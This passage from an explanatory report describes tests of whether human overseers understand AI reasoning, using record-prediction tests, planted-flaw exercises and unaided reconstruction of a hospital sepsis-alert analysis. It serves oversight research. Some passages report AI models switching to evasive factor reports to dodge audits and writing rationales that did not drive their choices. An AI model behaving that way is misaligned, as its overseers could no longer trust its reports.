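Two of these outcomes are mismatches, but neither proves that the record is bad, so the examiner has to investigate before blaming it. If the AI still chooses A under P1, the falsifier may have been invented to look good, or the AI may have been right to ignore it. The AI may also have added the missing check to A, which Lumbroso would report separately as a new option. If the AI switches to C because of the colour scheme, the record may omit a reason that influenced the choice. But the brief may also lack something the AI knew in the original session, or the AI may be inconsistent.

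Some results don't belong in the table. If the AI doesn't choose A on the unchanged brief, there is no baseline for comparison. If the record supports no prediction, as may happen when a falsifier gives only a price, the examiner should report that and not count it as a predicted hold. P2 has a similar problem because "the choice reopens" is neither a flip nor a hold unless the examiner decides beforehand what would count as one.

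Both kinds of mismatch occur in current models. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. In some cases where they had declined, Tafveez changed one factor and asked again. Mentioning that a specific report might exist, instead of only general background records, reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model. But only 20% to 68% of the models' new explanations mentioned this change. Raising the stated probability of a problem produced the opposite mismatch in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over 90% of its explanations mentioned the increase, but only 30% of its decisions changed. Tafveez picked cases where a change was likely to matter, and no second reader made predictions, so these figures don't show how often a record test would find a mismatch.

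### Records written to pass

Reasons that only look good can easily pass the first step alone. An AI trained to win approval could write a clear falsifier that had no influence on its choice. The reader would predict a flip under P1 and point to the right sentence, and the record would get full marks. The second step catches this if the AI still chooses A when the condition is met.

The perturbations determine how much the second step catches. P1 repeats the falsifier almost word for word, so the reader only has to look up the answer. P2 is harder because the reader must apply the rationale to a case the record doesn't mention. The examiner should choose perturbations after the AI has written the record, so the AI can't prepare for them.

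Some perturbations should also be unrelated to what the record contains. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that report how much each factor influenced an answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor can check only some factors, and penalises the model for errors. If the auditor concentrates on the factors reported as important, the model does best by reporting that nothing mattered, because it then avoids every check. If the auditor instead rewards the model for each factor it names, the model gains by naming factors that had no influence. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models almost always switched between honest and evasive reports as the audit rule changed.

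Their remedy is to assign some checks without regard to the report. If there are *m* factors and *k* checks, and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the reported importance of factor *j*, the expected number of checks on that factor is

*αk*/*m* + (1 − *α*)*kp*<sub>*j*</sub>/Σ*p*,

where Σ*p* is the sum of all the reported importances and *α* is the share of checks assigned independently. With five factors, two checks and *α* = 0.5, every factor has at least a 20% chance of a check, even if the model reports its importance as zero. For the sepsis report, the examiner could draw half the perturbations from the facts in the brief before opening the report.

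Even an AI that isn't evading scrutiny may misjudge what would change its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to alter a case so that their own prediction would reverse. The alterations usually worked but were often far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house allowed. When asked for the smallest alteration that would work, o3 reversed its prediction only about 40% of the time. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models and found that larger ones did better. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of alterations that worked. Both studies used older models, however, and Kalyvas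 and colleagues still advise testing such explanations instead of assuming that they are reliable.

A falsifier can be accurate and still tell the overseer little. "We would withdraw this recommendation if deaths doubled" is probably true of the sepsis report, but a much smaller rise in deaths should be enough to withdraw it. To find out whether a falsifier is close to the real limit, the examiner can try a much smaller change and see whether that already changes the recommendation.

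For decisions that follow formal rules, software can instead work out the conditions that would reverse them. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which a solver, a program that reasons from logical rules, derives both the decision and these conditions. A language model then puts the result into words. Using a solver removes the guesswork about what would change the decision, but somebody still has to get the rules and the patient's details right, and many verdicts can't be reduced to rules.

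### Unstable models and false premises

An inconsistent model will produce mismatches by chance, as in a prediction test. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents simulated financial data and asked whether they could forecast returns. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, a harmless perturbation such as P4 would seem to flip the choice in 15% of single comparisons. Liu's data contained at most a weak signal, and a clearer choice would probably vary less, but the examiner should still repeat the runs on both the original and the perturbed brief. If the AI chooses A in 19 of 20 runs on the original brief and 2 of 20 under P1, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

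An examiner who tests a record months later may also be unable to use the same version of the AI. OpenAI supplied Sol and Terra under undated names, so the models behind those names could change without notice, and the examiner may be testing a different model's reasons.

A correct prediction shows that the record helped a reader predict the AI's choice, which answers the AI question but not the evidence question. Suppose the hospital's brief wrongly stated that patients were equally ill in both periods. The AI will rely on that statement in every rerun, and the record may pass perfectly. A record may also pass if its falsifier is that the AI would recommend removing the alert only if the hospital had not yet paid for it. That would be a bad reason for a medical recommendation, but the director would be better off knowing it.

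Brandes makes a related distinction between a record that is specific enough to use and one that is true. Any check that uses only the record gives the same result whether the record is true or false, so establishing its truth requires outside evidence. The rerun provides some of that evidence, but only about how the AI responds to the brief.

The brief may be incomplete or altered, and readers are poor at noticing this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one careful change to each of 115 records of AI agents at work. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, and panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Yet 91% of the time, the same model could tell from an unaltered record which fault the agent had been working on. Comparing the record with a second log, kept by separate software, worked much better. On another set of records, this exposed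 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms among 84 unaltered records. For a record test, the hospital should therefore keep its own copy of the brief.

Nobody has yet published controlled results for the record test. Lumbroso has not run it even on the login example, although he and his collaborators have more than a thousand decision records they could use. Nobody knows yet whether records that pass the test help overseers catch mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare overseers who receive such records with overseers who receive only the AI's conclusion and its evidence.

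### Whether the record or the reader failed

A wrong prediction may be the reader's fault, which the examiner can check by giving the same record to several capable readers. As in the later study by Mayne and colleagues, an error that all the readers make suggests a fault in the record. But if all the readers are language models, they may share a weakness that people lack.

The examiner also needs predictions from readers who see the options and the recommendation but none of the reasons, as in the two-phase test by Hong and Roth. If these readers predict the decision as well as readers with the full record, the reasons didn't help.

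A hospital could first run the record test on the sepsis report, then give the director the same perturbations. She should predict what the AI would recommend, because the independent readers predicted that too. The table assumes that the reruns were stable.

| Independent readers with the record | Director | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all right, and better than readers without the reasons | Wrong | The record is usable, but she didn't use it correctly |
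| Nearly all wrong in the same way | Wrong | The record misleads its readers or omits a reason |
| Divided | Wrong | The record leaves the question open, so her error shows little about her |
| Nearly all wrong | Right | She knows the AI's habits, has other knowledge or guessed |

In the first case, the examiner can ask her which sentence she relied on. If she misread it, she may need only a short conversation, but if she never looked at the reasons, a clearer report won't help. In the second and third cases, the hospital should have the report rewritten and test her again with new perturbations.

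## Catching flaws planted on purpose

An overseer who can predict how a verdict would change if the facts changed may still overlook a mistake in the report. In the planted-flaw test, an examiner deliberately adds a mistake to see whether the overseer catches it, much as she would have to in her ordinary job. The AI's own mistakes would be more realistic, but the examiner may not know about them.

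The examiner starts with reports that independent experts have checked and consider sound. She copies some of them, puts one flaw into each copy, and records the flaw, its location and whether it should change the verdict. Then she mixes the flawed copies with sound reports. The overseer doesn't know which reports contain flaws or how many do, and never sees two versions of the same report, since comparing them would reveal the change. For each report, the overseer accepts or rejects the verdict and describes anything wrong with it. The examiner counts how many planted flaws the overseer catches and how many false alarms the overseer raises by objecting to sound reports.

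A hospital that only wants to test its medical director on the sepsis report can show her one flawed copy before the real report. This is quick but much less informative. Suppose half of all directors understand the argument, and 80% of those who do would catch the flaw, compared with 20% of those who don't. If the director catches it, the chance that she understands rises from 50% to 80%. But she may find fault with every report she reads, and the examiner can't tell from a single report.

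### Two flaws in the sepsis report

The examiner could misprint the death rate after the alert as 5.6% and leave the figures of 325 deaths and 5,000 patients unchanged. Anyone can divide one by the other and get 6.5% without knowing what sepsis is. The misprint also makes little difference to the verdict, because deaths fell either way.

A better planted flaw changes which patients the figures include. Suppose the alert needs two hours of readings before it can fire, and 75 of the 400 patients who died before the hospital introduced it died within two hours of arriving. The examiner adds a sentence to the report saying that the later figures leave out patients who died before the alert could fire. The earlier figures still include everyone. Leaving out the same kind of patient from the earlier figures would give 325 deaths among 4,925 patients, or 6.6%, almost the same as the 6.5% afterwards.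 The alert seems to save lives only because the later figures leave out some of the deaths.

Every percentage in this version is correct, so checking the arithmetic won't expose the flaw. To find it, the director needs to know that the argument compares two groups of patients and see that the new sentence makes those groups different. She doesn't need to know that there were 75 early deaths.

The examiner should score the two kinds of flaw separately. In a test with ten misprints and ten unfair comparisons, an overseer who catches every misprint but no unfair comparisons scores 10 out of 20. She has read carefully without following the arguments. An overseer who catches five of each gets the same score but has shown some grasp of the reasoning.

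Subtle flaws take some effort to plant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a program should have made several separate lists, but the altered version made several references to a single list. The program runs, and its output looks right until an edit to one list changes all of them. The programmers explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing a colleague's work, and the researchers used these explanations as an answer key. The programmers also tried each bug on an AI reviewer, and if it caught the bug in all three attempts, they were told to plant a trickier one.

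### Scoring catches and false alarms

Suppose two reviewers each read 20 flawed and 80 sound reports. Both catch 16 of the flaws, but one objects to far more of the sound reports than the other.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws caught, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Sound reports flagged, of 80 | 8 (10%) | 48 (60%) |
| Share of flagged reports that contained a flaw | 67% | 25% |
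| *d′* | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each report arouses some amount of suspicion, and that flawed reports arouse more on average, though the two overlap. The reviewer objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the share of flawed reports a reviewer catches, *F* is the share of sound reports she flags, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve. For Reviewer A, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′*, the difference between them, is 2.12. For Reviewer B, *z*(0.8) is again 0.84 but *z*(0.6) is 0.25, so *d′* is 0.59. Someone who flags 60% of all reports at random has a *d′* of zero.

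Reviewer B catches as many flaws as Reviewer A only because B's threshold is low. If A lowered her threshold until she also flagged 60% of the sound reports, the theory predicts she would catch about 99% of the flawed ones.

B is right about only 48 of the 100 reports, so B has lower accuracy than a person who approves them all unread, who would be right about 80. A hospital might still prefer B if a missed flaw could kill patients and a false alarm wastes only ten minutes.

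*d′* also allows a fairer comparison of the people and the AI that looked for altered records in Dai and colleagues' study. The value was about 0.95 for the panels of three people and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 5, which caught somewhat more alterations and raised half as many false alarms.

These scores are imprecise when the test is short. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 flaws might have a true catch rate from about 58% to 92%. A perfect score can't be used directly, because *z*(1) is infinite. Examiners commonly avoid this by adding half to each count and one to each total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

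The examiner also has to check the false alarms, because a report she considered sound may contain a mistake that the AI made and the experts missed. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the criticism and, in 24% of these cases, agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without the criticism, a second person rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. If five of Reviewer A's eight false alarms turn out to be real flaws, she has flagged only 3 of 75 sound reports, and her *d′* rises to 2.6.

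### Estimating the flaws nobody planted

Planted flaws can also help an organisation estimate how many natural ones its reviewers are missing. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s, and programmers call it error seeding. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch has tags.

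Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, along with 12 that nobody planted. She seems to find 80% of flaws, so the 12 should be 80% of the natural ones:

natural flaws in total = natural flaws found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found) = 12 × 20/16 = 15.

The estimate that only three natural flaws remain assumes that they are as easy to find as planted ones. If she is only half as likely to find a natural flaw, she has found 40% of them, so there are 30 in total and 18 remain. In that case, an organisation that trusted the first estimate would wrongly think it had nearly finished.

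It is unclear whether planted or natural flaws are easier to find. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs they had planted with natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers, and found that the planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more serious on average. However, a person had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so the comparison left out those that everyone overlooks, which are the ones the estimate is supposed to reveal.

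A second reviewer can provide a rough check. Suppose she works independently and finds 10 natural flaws. If eight of them are among the 12 the first reviewer found, the first reviewer does seem to catch about 80% of natural flaws. If only four are, the first reviewer's catch rate is closer to 40%. The check fails if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of flaw, as two doctors with no statistical training might.

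### Journal reviewers and airport screeners

Medical journals have tested hundreds of experts by planting errors in manuscripts and sending them out for peer review. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a report of an invented drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, to the reviewers of an American journal of emergency medicine. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported adding eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted. The 221 reviewers mentioned an average of two.

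Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment with the *BMJ*'s reviewers in 2008. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers received three published trial reports, with the authors' names removed and errors added. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the number of errors as nine major and five minor. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found on average 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

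Experts asked to find faults reported between a quarter and a third of the serious ones. They may have noticed more than they reported, since a reviewer who finds one fatal error has little reason to list the other eight. An examiner can avoid this problem by planting only one flaw in each report. The experiments also can't show how often the same reviewers would have objected to a sound paper, because every manuscript was flawed.

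Airports plant flaws in screeners' everyday work. With threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener knows that this happens but not when. Whether she presses the alarm button or lets the bag through, she then learns from a message that the threat was fictional. The airport gets a running record of each screener's catches without putting a real weapon on the conveyor belt.

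Examiners can learn from research on visual search, although recognising an object takes much less understanding than following an argument. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that people missed more tools when they were rare mainly because they had become less willing to say that one was there, not because they saw less well.

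An overseer may catch a much larger share of the flaws in a test where 20% of the reports are flawed than in ordinary work, where perhaps 1% are. The examiner can make the test more realistic by planting fewer flaws, but then she needs many more reports. To include 20 flawed reports at a rate of 1%, she would need 2,000 reports in total.

### When the reviewer has an AI to help

The journal experiments tested people on their own, but today's overseers can ask an AI to look for flaws. In an early OpenAI study of this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote short summaries about some aspect of a story or article. For each, the same person also wrote a misleading summary with a hard-to-detect flaw and noted what it was. Other people, who had not seen the text before, then listed all the faults they could find. Some worked alone,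 while others also saw eight criticisms written by an AI. The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether the reviewers had found the intended flaw.

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people with the AI's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The paper reports that 71% of the criticisms from people with help were valid, compared with 73% from people without, so the help did not simply make people complain more. The paper also concedes that judging these summaries is not difficult and takes only about ten minutes. People working alone still missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, perhaps partly because their instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed.

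The rise from 27% to 45% shows that a person with an AI catches more flaws than a person alone, but not that the person understood more. Participants could adopt one of the AI's criticisms by clicking a button. Those with help got most of their criticisms this way and edited only 15% of those they adopted. Some must have checked the criticism against the text before clicking, but someone who hadn't would have received the same credit.

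In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared programmers with two AI reviewers, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version they had trained to find bugs. The programmers had a median of five years' experience in the language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but both AI reviewers caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the programmers' shorter lists of comments, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The AI reviewers also invented many more problems than people did. When programmers started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the ones they disagreed with, they produced more complete reviews than programmers alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone.

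Those AI systems are long out of date, and newer ones are better at finding flaws. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell when an AI is wrong if they have plenty of time but no second AI to help. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew would be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. The errors were GPT-4's own, so the doubt about whether planted flaws are realistic doesn't apply.

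Participants were right 74% of the time and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by copying its answers. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many seem to have taken finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it, but in these unfamiliar subjects they often didn't know what evidence against it would look like. Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, and they scored 73%. The questions were of limited help, since experts thought only 39% of those about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

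A well-meaning overseer with plenty of time can therefore still miss a flaw. The medical director could spend an afternoon reading about sepsis alerts, find several articles in favour of them, and become more confident in a report whose comparison is unfair. The examiner can ask her to point to the weakest step in the argument instead of relying on her confidence.

### Saying that something is wrong and saying what

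A reviewer can correctly reject a flawed report for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. They tested whether AI models, and in some subjects people, could tell that an answer was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed answers but worse at identifying the flaws.

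The table gives the share of flaws that human experts and the best AI model identified correctly.

| Material | Human experts | Best AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences in answers about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Flawed arguments about programs that reach the right conclusion | 26% | 40% |

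The medical figure for humans comes from a single clinician, and the surgery figure is a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. This is too little evidence to conclude that doctors catch flaws well in surgery but poorly in other fields of medicine. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

The bottom row is the most relevant to overseers. People and models both found it much harder to identify bad reasoning when it led to the right conclusion. An overseer who already agrees with the recommendation has no obvious reason to look for flaws. But if the director can't find a flaw in an argument for a conclusion she likes, she probably can't explain why the argument holds either. An examiner should therefore include some flaws that leave the verdict correct, and have several experts review them first, because the experts in this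 part of the study often disagreed about what the flaw was.

These results suggest that a planted-flaw test should count a catch only when the overseer identifies the flaw. For the sepsis report, "The later figures leave out people who died early, and the earlier ones don't" would count, but "I'm not convinced by the comparison" would not. The examiner can also keep a looser count that includes vague objections. If that count is much higher than the strict one, the overseer either has good instincts but can't explain them, or objects to most things.

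### Mystery shopping in British guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, suggests testing people who review AI decisions much as mystery shoppers test staff. *Human review*, a page in its audit toolkit, proposes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

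Taken literally, this means that someone gives the reviewer misleading information after she disagrees with the AI, presumably to see whether she backs down. That would test how firmly she holds her view, so a reviewer who stubbornly defended a mistaken objection would do well. The ICO may instead have meant that an organisation should show reviewers misleading output and see whether they disagree with it, which would be a planted-flaw test. This fits the aim better, but the toolkit doesn't explain how to run or score the exercise, and it lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. The ICO expects organisations to take other steps, such as logging when and why reviewers overrule the AI and giving reviewers a manageable caseload.

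The ICO's older guidance on human oversight relies on monitoring, advising organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may legally count as fully automated, which brings extra restrictions. An ICO chapter on fairness (2023) also recommends recording when reviewers overrule the AI, to help evaluate both the reviewers and the system.

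Records of how often reviewers overrule an AI are hard to interpret without known errors. If reviewers overrule 1% of decisions, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. If the organisation plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 45, the low rate suggests that the AI is good. If they catch only five, it suggests automation bias or overwork.

The older guidance comes close to two of the tests when it discusses how to tell whether people can interpret a system. It suggests asking whether the reviewer can predict how the output will change with different inputs, which is effectively a prediction test. It also suggests asking whether she can identify when the output might be wrong, and a planted-flaw test is one way to find out.

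The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM), such as having the authority to change the decision and the training to understand the system's logic and limitations. It offers no test of whether a reviewer understands them. It also warns that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, but this refers to organisations where a human reviews only some of the decisions. An organisation whose reviewers look at every decision could still test those reviewers on a sample.

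The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Catching flaws without understanding

An overseer may find a planted flaw because it looks planted. If the examiner adds a clumsy sentence to a report in an AI's smooth prose, the director may notice the change of style and guess that the flaw is there. To prevent this, the examiner can make harmless changes to the sound reports too, so that an odd sentence doesn't always mean a flaw. She can also ask someone with no medical or statistical training to guess which reports contain flaws. If that person does much better than chance, the planted flaws are too obvious. McAleese and colleagues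 did something similar with software when they trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the small models had difficulty.

An overseer can also catch planted flaws without understanding the report, by being suspicious of everything. Counting false alarms exposes an overseer who rejects most reports, but it may not expose one who lists many possible objections to each. McAleese and colleagues found that when AI reviewers made more claims, they were more likely to catch a bug but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary problems. A director who lists 15 worries about every report will probably include "the two groups may not be comparable" somewhere. The examiner can ask for the single most serious flaw, or count each unfounded objection as a false alarm.

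An overseer can also catch planted flaws by following a checklist, without understanding them. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers planted ten errors in each of five medical papers by breaking published guidelines on how to report research. This suits a training course, because the errors match what the course teaches. But someone with the guidelines open can tick off what is missing without knowing why it matters. The examiner can therefore ask the director what difference a flaw makes, such as whether leaving early deaths out of the later figures makes the alert look better or worse than it is. The examiner also needs to plant flaws that no standard checklist covers.

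Some overseers will catch flaws only in subjects they already know. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they sent the chatbot no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. An overseer who did the same, and who knew medicine but not statistics, might catch a false statement about antibiotics but accept every statistical flaw. A test containing mostly medical errors would make her seem better at catching flaws than she is.

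Overseers also read more carefully when they know they are taking a test. This matters less if the examiner only wants to know whether the director can follow the argument, because someone who doesn't understand it won't spot an unfair comparison just by concentrating. But a good score on a test she knows about doesn't show that she reads reports this closely when 30 of them are waiting. To find that out, the hospital has to plant flaws in her ordinary work.

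Like the others, this test fails if an AI points out the flaw to the overseer. Supervising the test and taking the AI away is easier than using only flaws that an AI misses, as the programmers in the CriticGPT study tried to do. A well-informed person will often miss a flaw that a good AI misses, and the next model may find it anyway.

If the hospital lets overseers use an AI in their daily work, it has reason to test them both with and without it. Suppose the director catches 5 of 20 planted flaws alone and 17 with the AI. Together they are a useful check on reports, but she contributes little and would be a poor safeguard against a flaw that the AI misses. The hospital could measure her contribution by showing her a mix of true and false criticisms from the AI and seeing which she rejects.

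### Missing flaws despite understanding

An overseer who fully understands an argument may still fail to report a flaw in it. She may notice that 5.6% should be 6.5% but say nothing because she thinks the error doesn't affect the recommendation. The examiner can avoid this by asking overseers to report even minor errors and asking separately whether each one changes the verdict.

Other flaws depend on facts that the report doesn't contain. Suppose the examiner changes how long the alert needs before it can fire, from two hours to 20 minutes. The director can't detect this by reasoning about the comparison, because she would have to know the equipment. Some programmers in the CriticGPT study similarly missed bugs because they had never used the software library involved. A flaw of this kind is a valid test only if the hospital expects the director to know such details.

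The director may also object to something the examiner didn't plant. If she rejects the flawed sepsis report because the hospital hired 20 more nurses in the same year, she has missed the planted flaw but found a real weakness that isn't in the answer key. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers without AI help found about 0.18 valid criticisms per summary that the writer had not thought of, or roughly one for every six summaries. An examiner who checks only for the intended flaw would give no credit for these. The examiner should record them separately and still give the director another report, because the director has not yet shown that she can find the kind of flaw being tested.

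Reasonable trust can also produce a false fail. In most hospitals, a medical director expects the analysts to have counted the patients properly, and recounting them would waste her time. The examiner should say beforehand which parts of the report the director has to check. If nobody checks the rest, the fault is in how the hospital divides the work, and testing the director won't fix it.

### Putting errors into live work

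Planting flaws in ordinary work shows how overseers behave when they aren't expecting a test, but a flaw that nobody catches may do real harm. If the director approves a flawed report and the hospital acts on it, patients could suffer. Airports avoid this because the software reveals within seconds that the bomb is fictional. A hospital could similarly send every approval to the examiner first, so that she can replace the flawed copy with the sound one before anyone acts on it.

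Planting flaws in real cases works only if the examiner keeps a reliable list of them and someone is always on duty to use it. For urgent decisions, even a short delay may be too long. If a nurse has two minutes to decide whether to act on an alert, the hospital should test her with simulated patients instead. Where decisions concern real people, such as loan applicants, the organisation can invent the applicants as well as the errors, so that no real applicant is denied a loan because a reviewer missed a planted error.

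Planting flaws also takes time. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each report, 20 extra reports take ten hours of her year, and experts have to prepare them. Even then, the hospital knows her catch rate only to within about 17 percentage points either way. Pooling results would give a more precise figure for its reviewers as a group, which would show whether review works in general but not which reviewers to worry about.

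Overseers may also become less conscientious if they know that errors have been planted. A director who finds a serious error might assume it is another test and that someone already knows about it. The hospital can require her to report every error in the same way, and tell her promptly whether each one was planted. It is probably best to tell overseers that tests will happen but not when, as airports do. Secret tests would give a more accurate result the first time, but a director who discovers one may look for tricks long afterwards instead of reading the reports.

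Finally, planted errors can get into the AI's training data. The ICO's older guidance suggests that organisations might use successfully challenged decisions as new training data, and its toolkit warns that reviewers' mistakes can corrupt a system. If the hospital trains its AI on past reports and the director's responses to them, it has to remove the planted flaws first. Otherwise, each flaw she missed will appear in the training data as part of a report that an expert read and approved.

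## Rebuilding the argument without help

In unaided reconstruction, the examiner takes away the AI and its report and asks the overseer to rebuild the argument for the verdict herself. (Lumbroso's record test is roughly the reverse, since his reader has only the record.) Unaided reconstruction is slow, and some overseers will hate it, but passing is good evidence that the overseer could defend or reconsider the verdict if the AI were unavailable or under suspicion.

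### What the examiner takes away and what she supplies

The medical director has to work without either the AI or the report, because the AI could write her a new argument in a minute and having the report would turn the exercise into an explain-back test. She can keep ordinary tools such as a spreadsheet or a statistics textbook, since the hospital isn't testing whether she can do arithmetic by hand.

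The difficulty then depends mostly on what the examiner gives her to work with.

| What the director receives | What she has to work out |
| --- | --- |
| The verdict and the report's premises (the death counts, and the fact that patients were equally ill) | How the premises support the verdict |
| The same, mixed with true but irrelevant facts, such as the price of the alert | Which facts matter, and how they support the verdict |
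| Only the question and the patient records | Which comparison to make, whether it is fair, and the verdict |

The hardest and most informative version of the test has the director work from the records without seeing the verdict. If she can see the verdict, she knows what conclusion she has to reach and can pick whatever facts lead to it.

The time limit should match how long the overseer has to make the actual decision. Lin and colleagues want overseers to be able to reconstruct reasoning under time pressure, which makes sense for a nurse who has two minutes to respond to an alert. A director deciding whether a hospital should keep its software has more time, so the test could allow an hour.

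The examiner also has to choose how long to wait after the director has read the report. After ten minutes she may still remember whole sentences, but after a week she will probably have to work from the reasons. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats performance after a delay and on new problems as part of what a person can do without AI. Fan cites an experiment with 120 people who took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A 45-day delay is probably too long for an overseer, who needs to understand the report when she signs it and can reread it if a problem comes up later. A delay of a few days would weaken her memory of the wording without penalizing her for ordinary forgetting.

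Finally, the examiner has to decide whether a different valid argument counts. For example, if the hospital introduced the alert one ward at a time, the director might compare wards with and without it in the same months. This is arguably better than the report's before-and-after comparison, because a change that affected the whole hospital would affect both groups. As in an explain-back test, she deserves credit for her argument but hasn't yet shown that she understands the report's, so the examiner can score the two separately.

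### The sepsis verdict from patient records

Suppose the director receives a spreadsheet showing the date each of the 10,000 patients arrived, how ill they were on arrival, whether the alert fired and whether they survived. The examiner asks, "Do these records support keeping the alert?"

Comparing the later patients for whom the alert fired with the other later patients is misleading. The alert fires when a patient shows signs of sepsis, so this compares sicker patients with healthier ones. The alert fired for 3,000 patients, of whom 240 died (8.0%). Among the other 2,000, 85 died (4.3%). In this comparison, the alert appears to almost double the risk of death.

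The director should instead compare everyone who came before the alert with everyone who came after it and check whether the two groups were equally ill.

| Condition on arrival | Deaths before the alert | Deaths after the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately ill | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) | 95 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Severely ill | 280 of 2,000 (14.0%) | 230 of 2,000 (11.5%) |
| All patients | 400 of 5,000 (8.0%) | 325 of 5,000 (6.5%) |

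Each period had the same mix of moderately and severely ill patients, and the death rate fell in both groups. If nothing had really changed, an overall difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The director should also point out what she can't learn from the records, such as whether the hospital changed its treatment of sepsis in the same month.

Before the test, the examiner writes down these steps and marks the essential ones. Choosing which groups to compare has to be one of them, because a director who compares patients by whether the alert fired has not rebuilt the argument, even if every percentage is right. If she gets stuck, the examiner can offer a hint, such as "Are the patients in your two groups alike?", and record that she needed it. Someone who recovers after that hint has shown less understanding than someone who needed none, but much more than someone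 who has to be told which groups to compare.

### Unaided checks in software, healthcare and education

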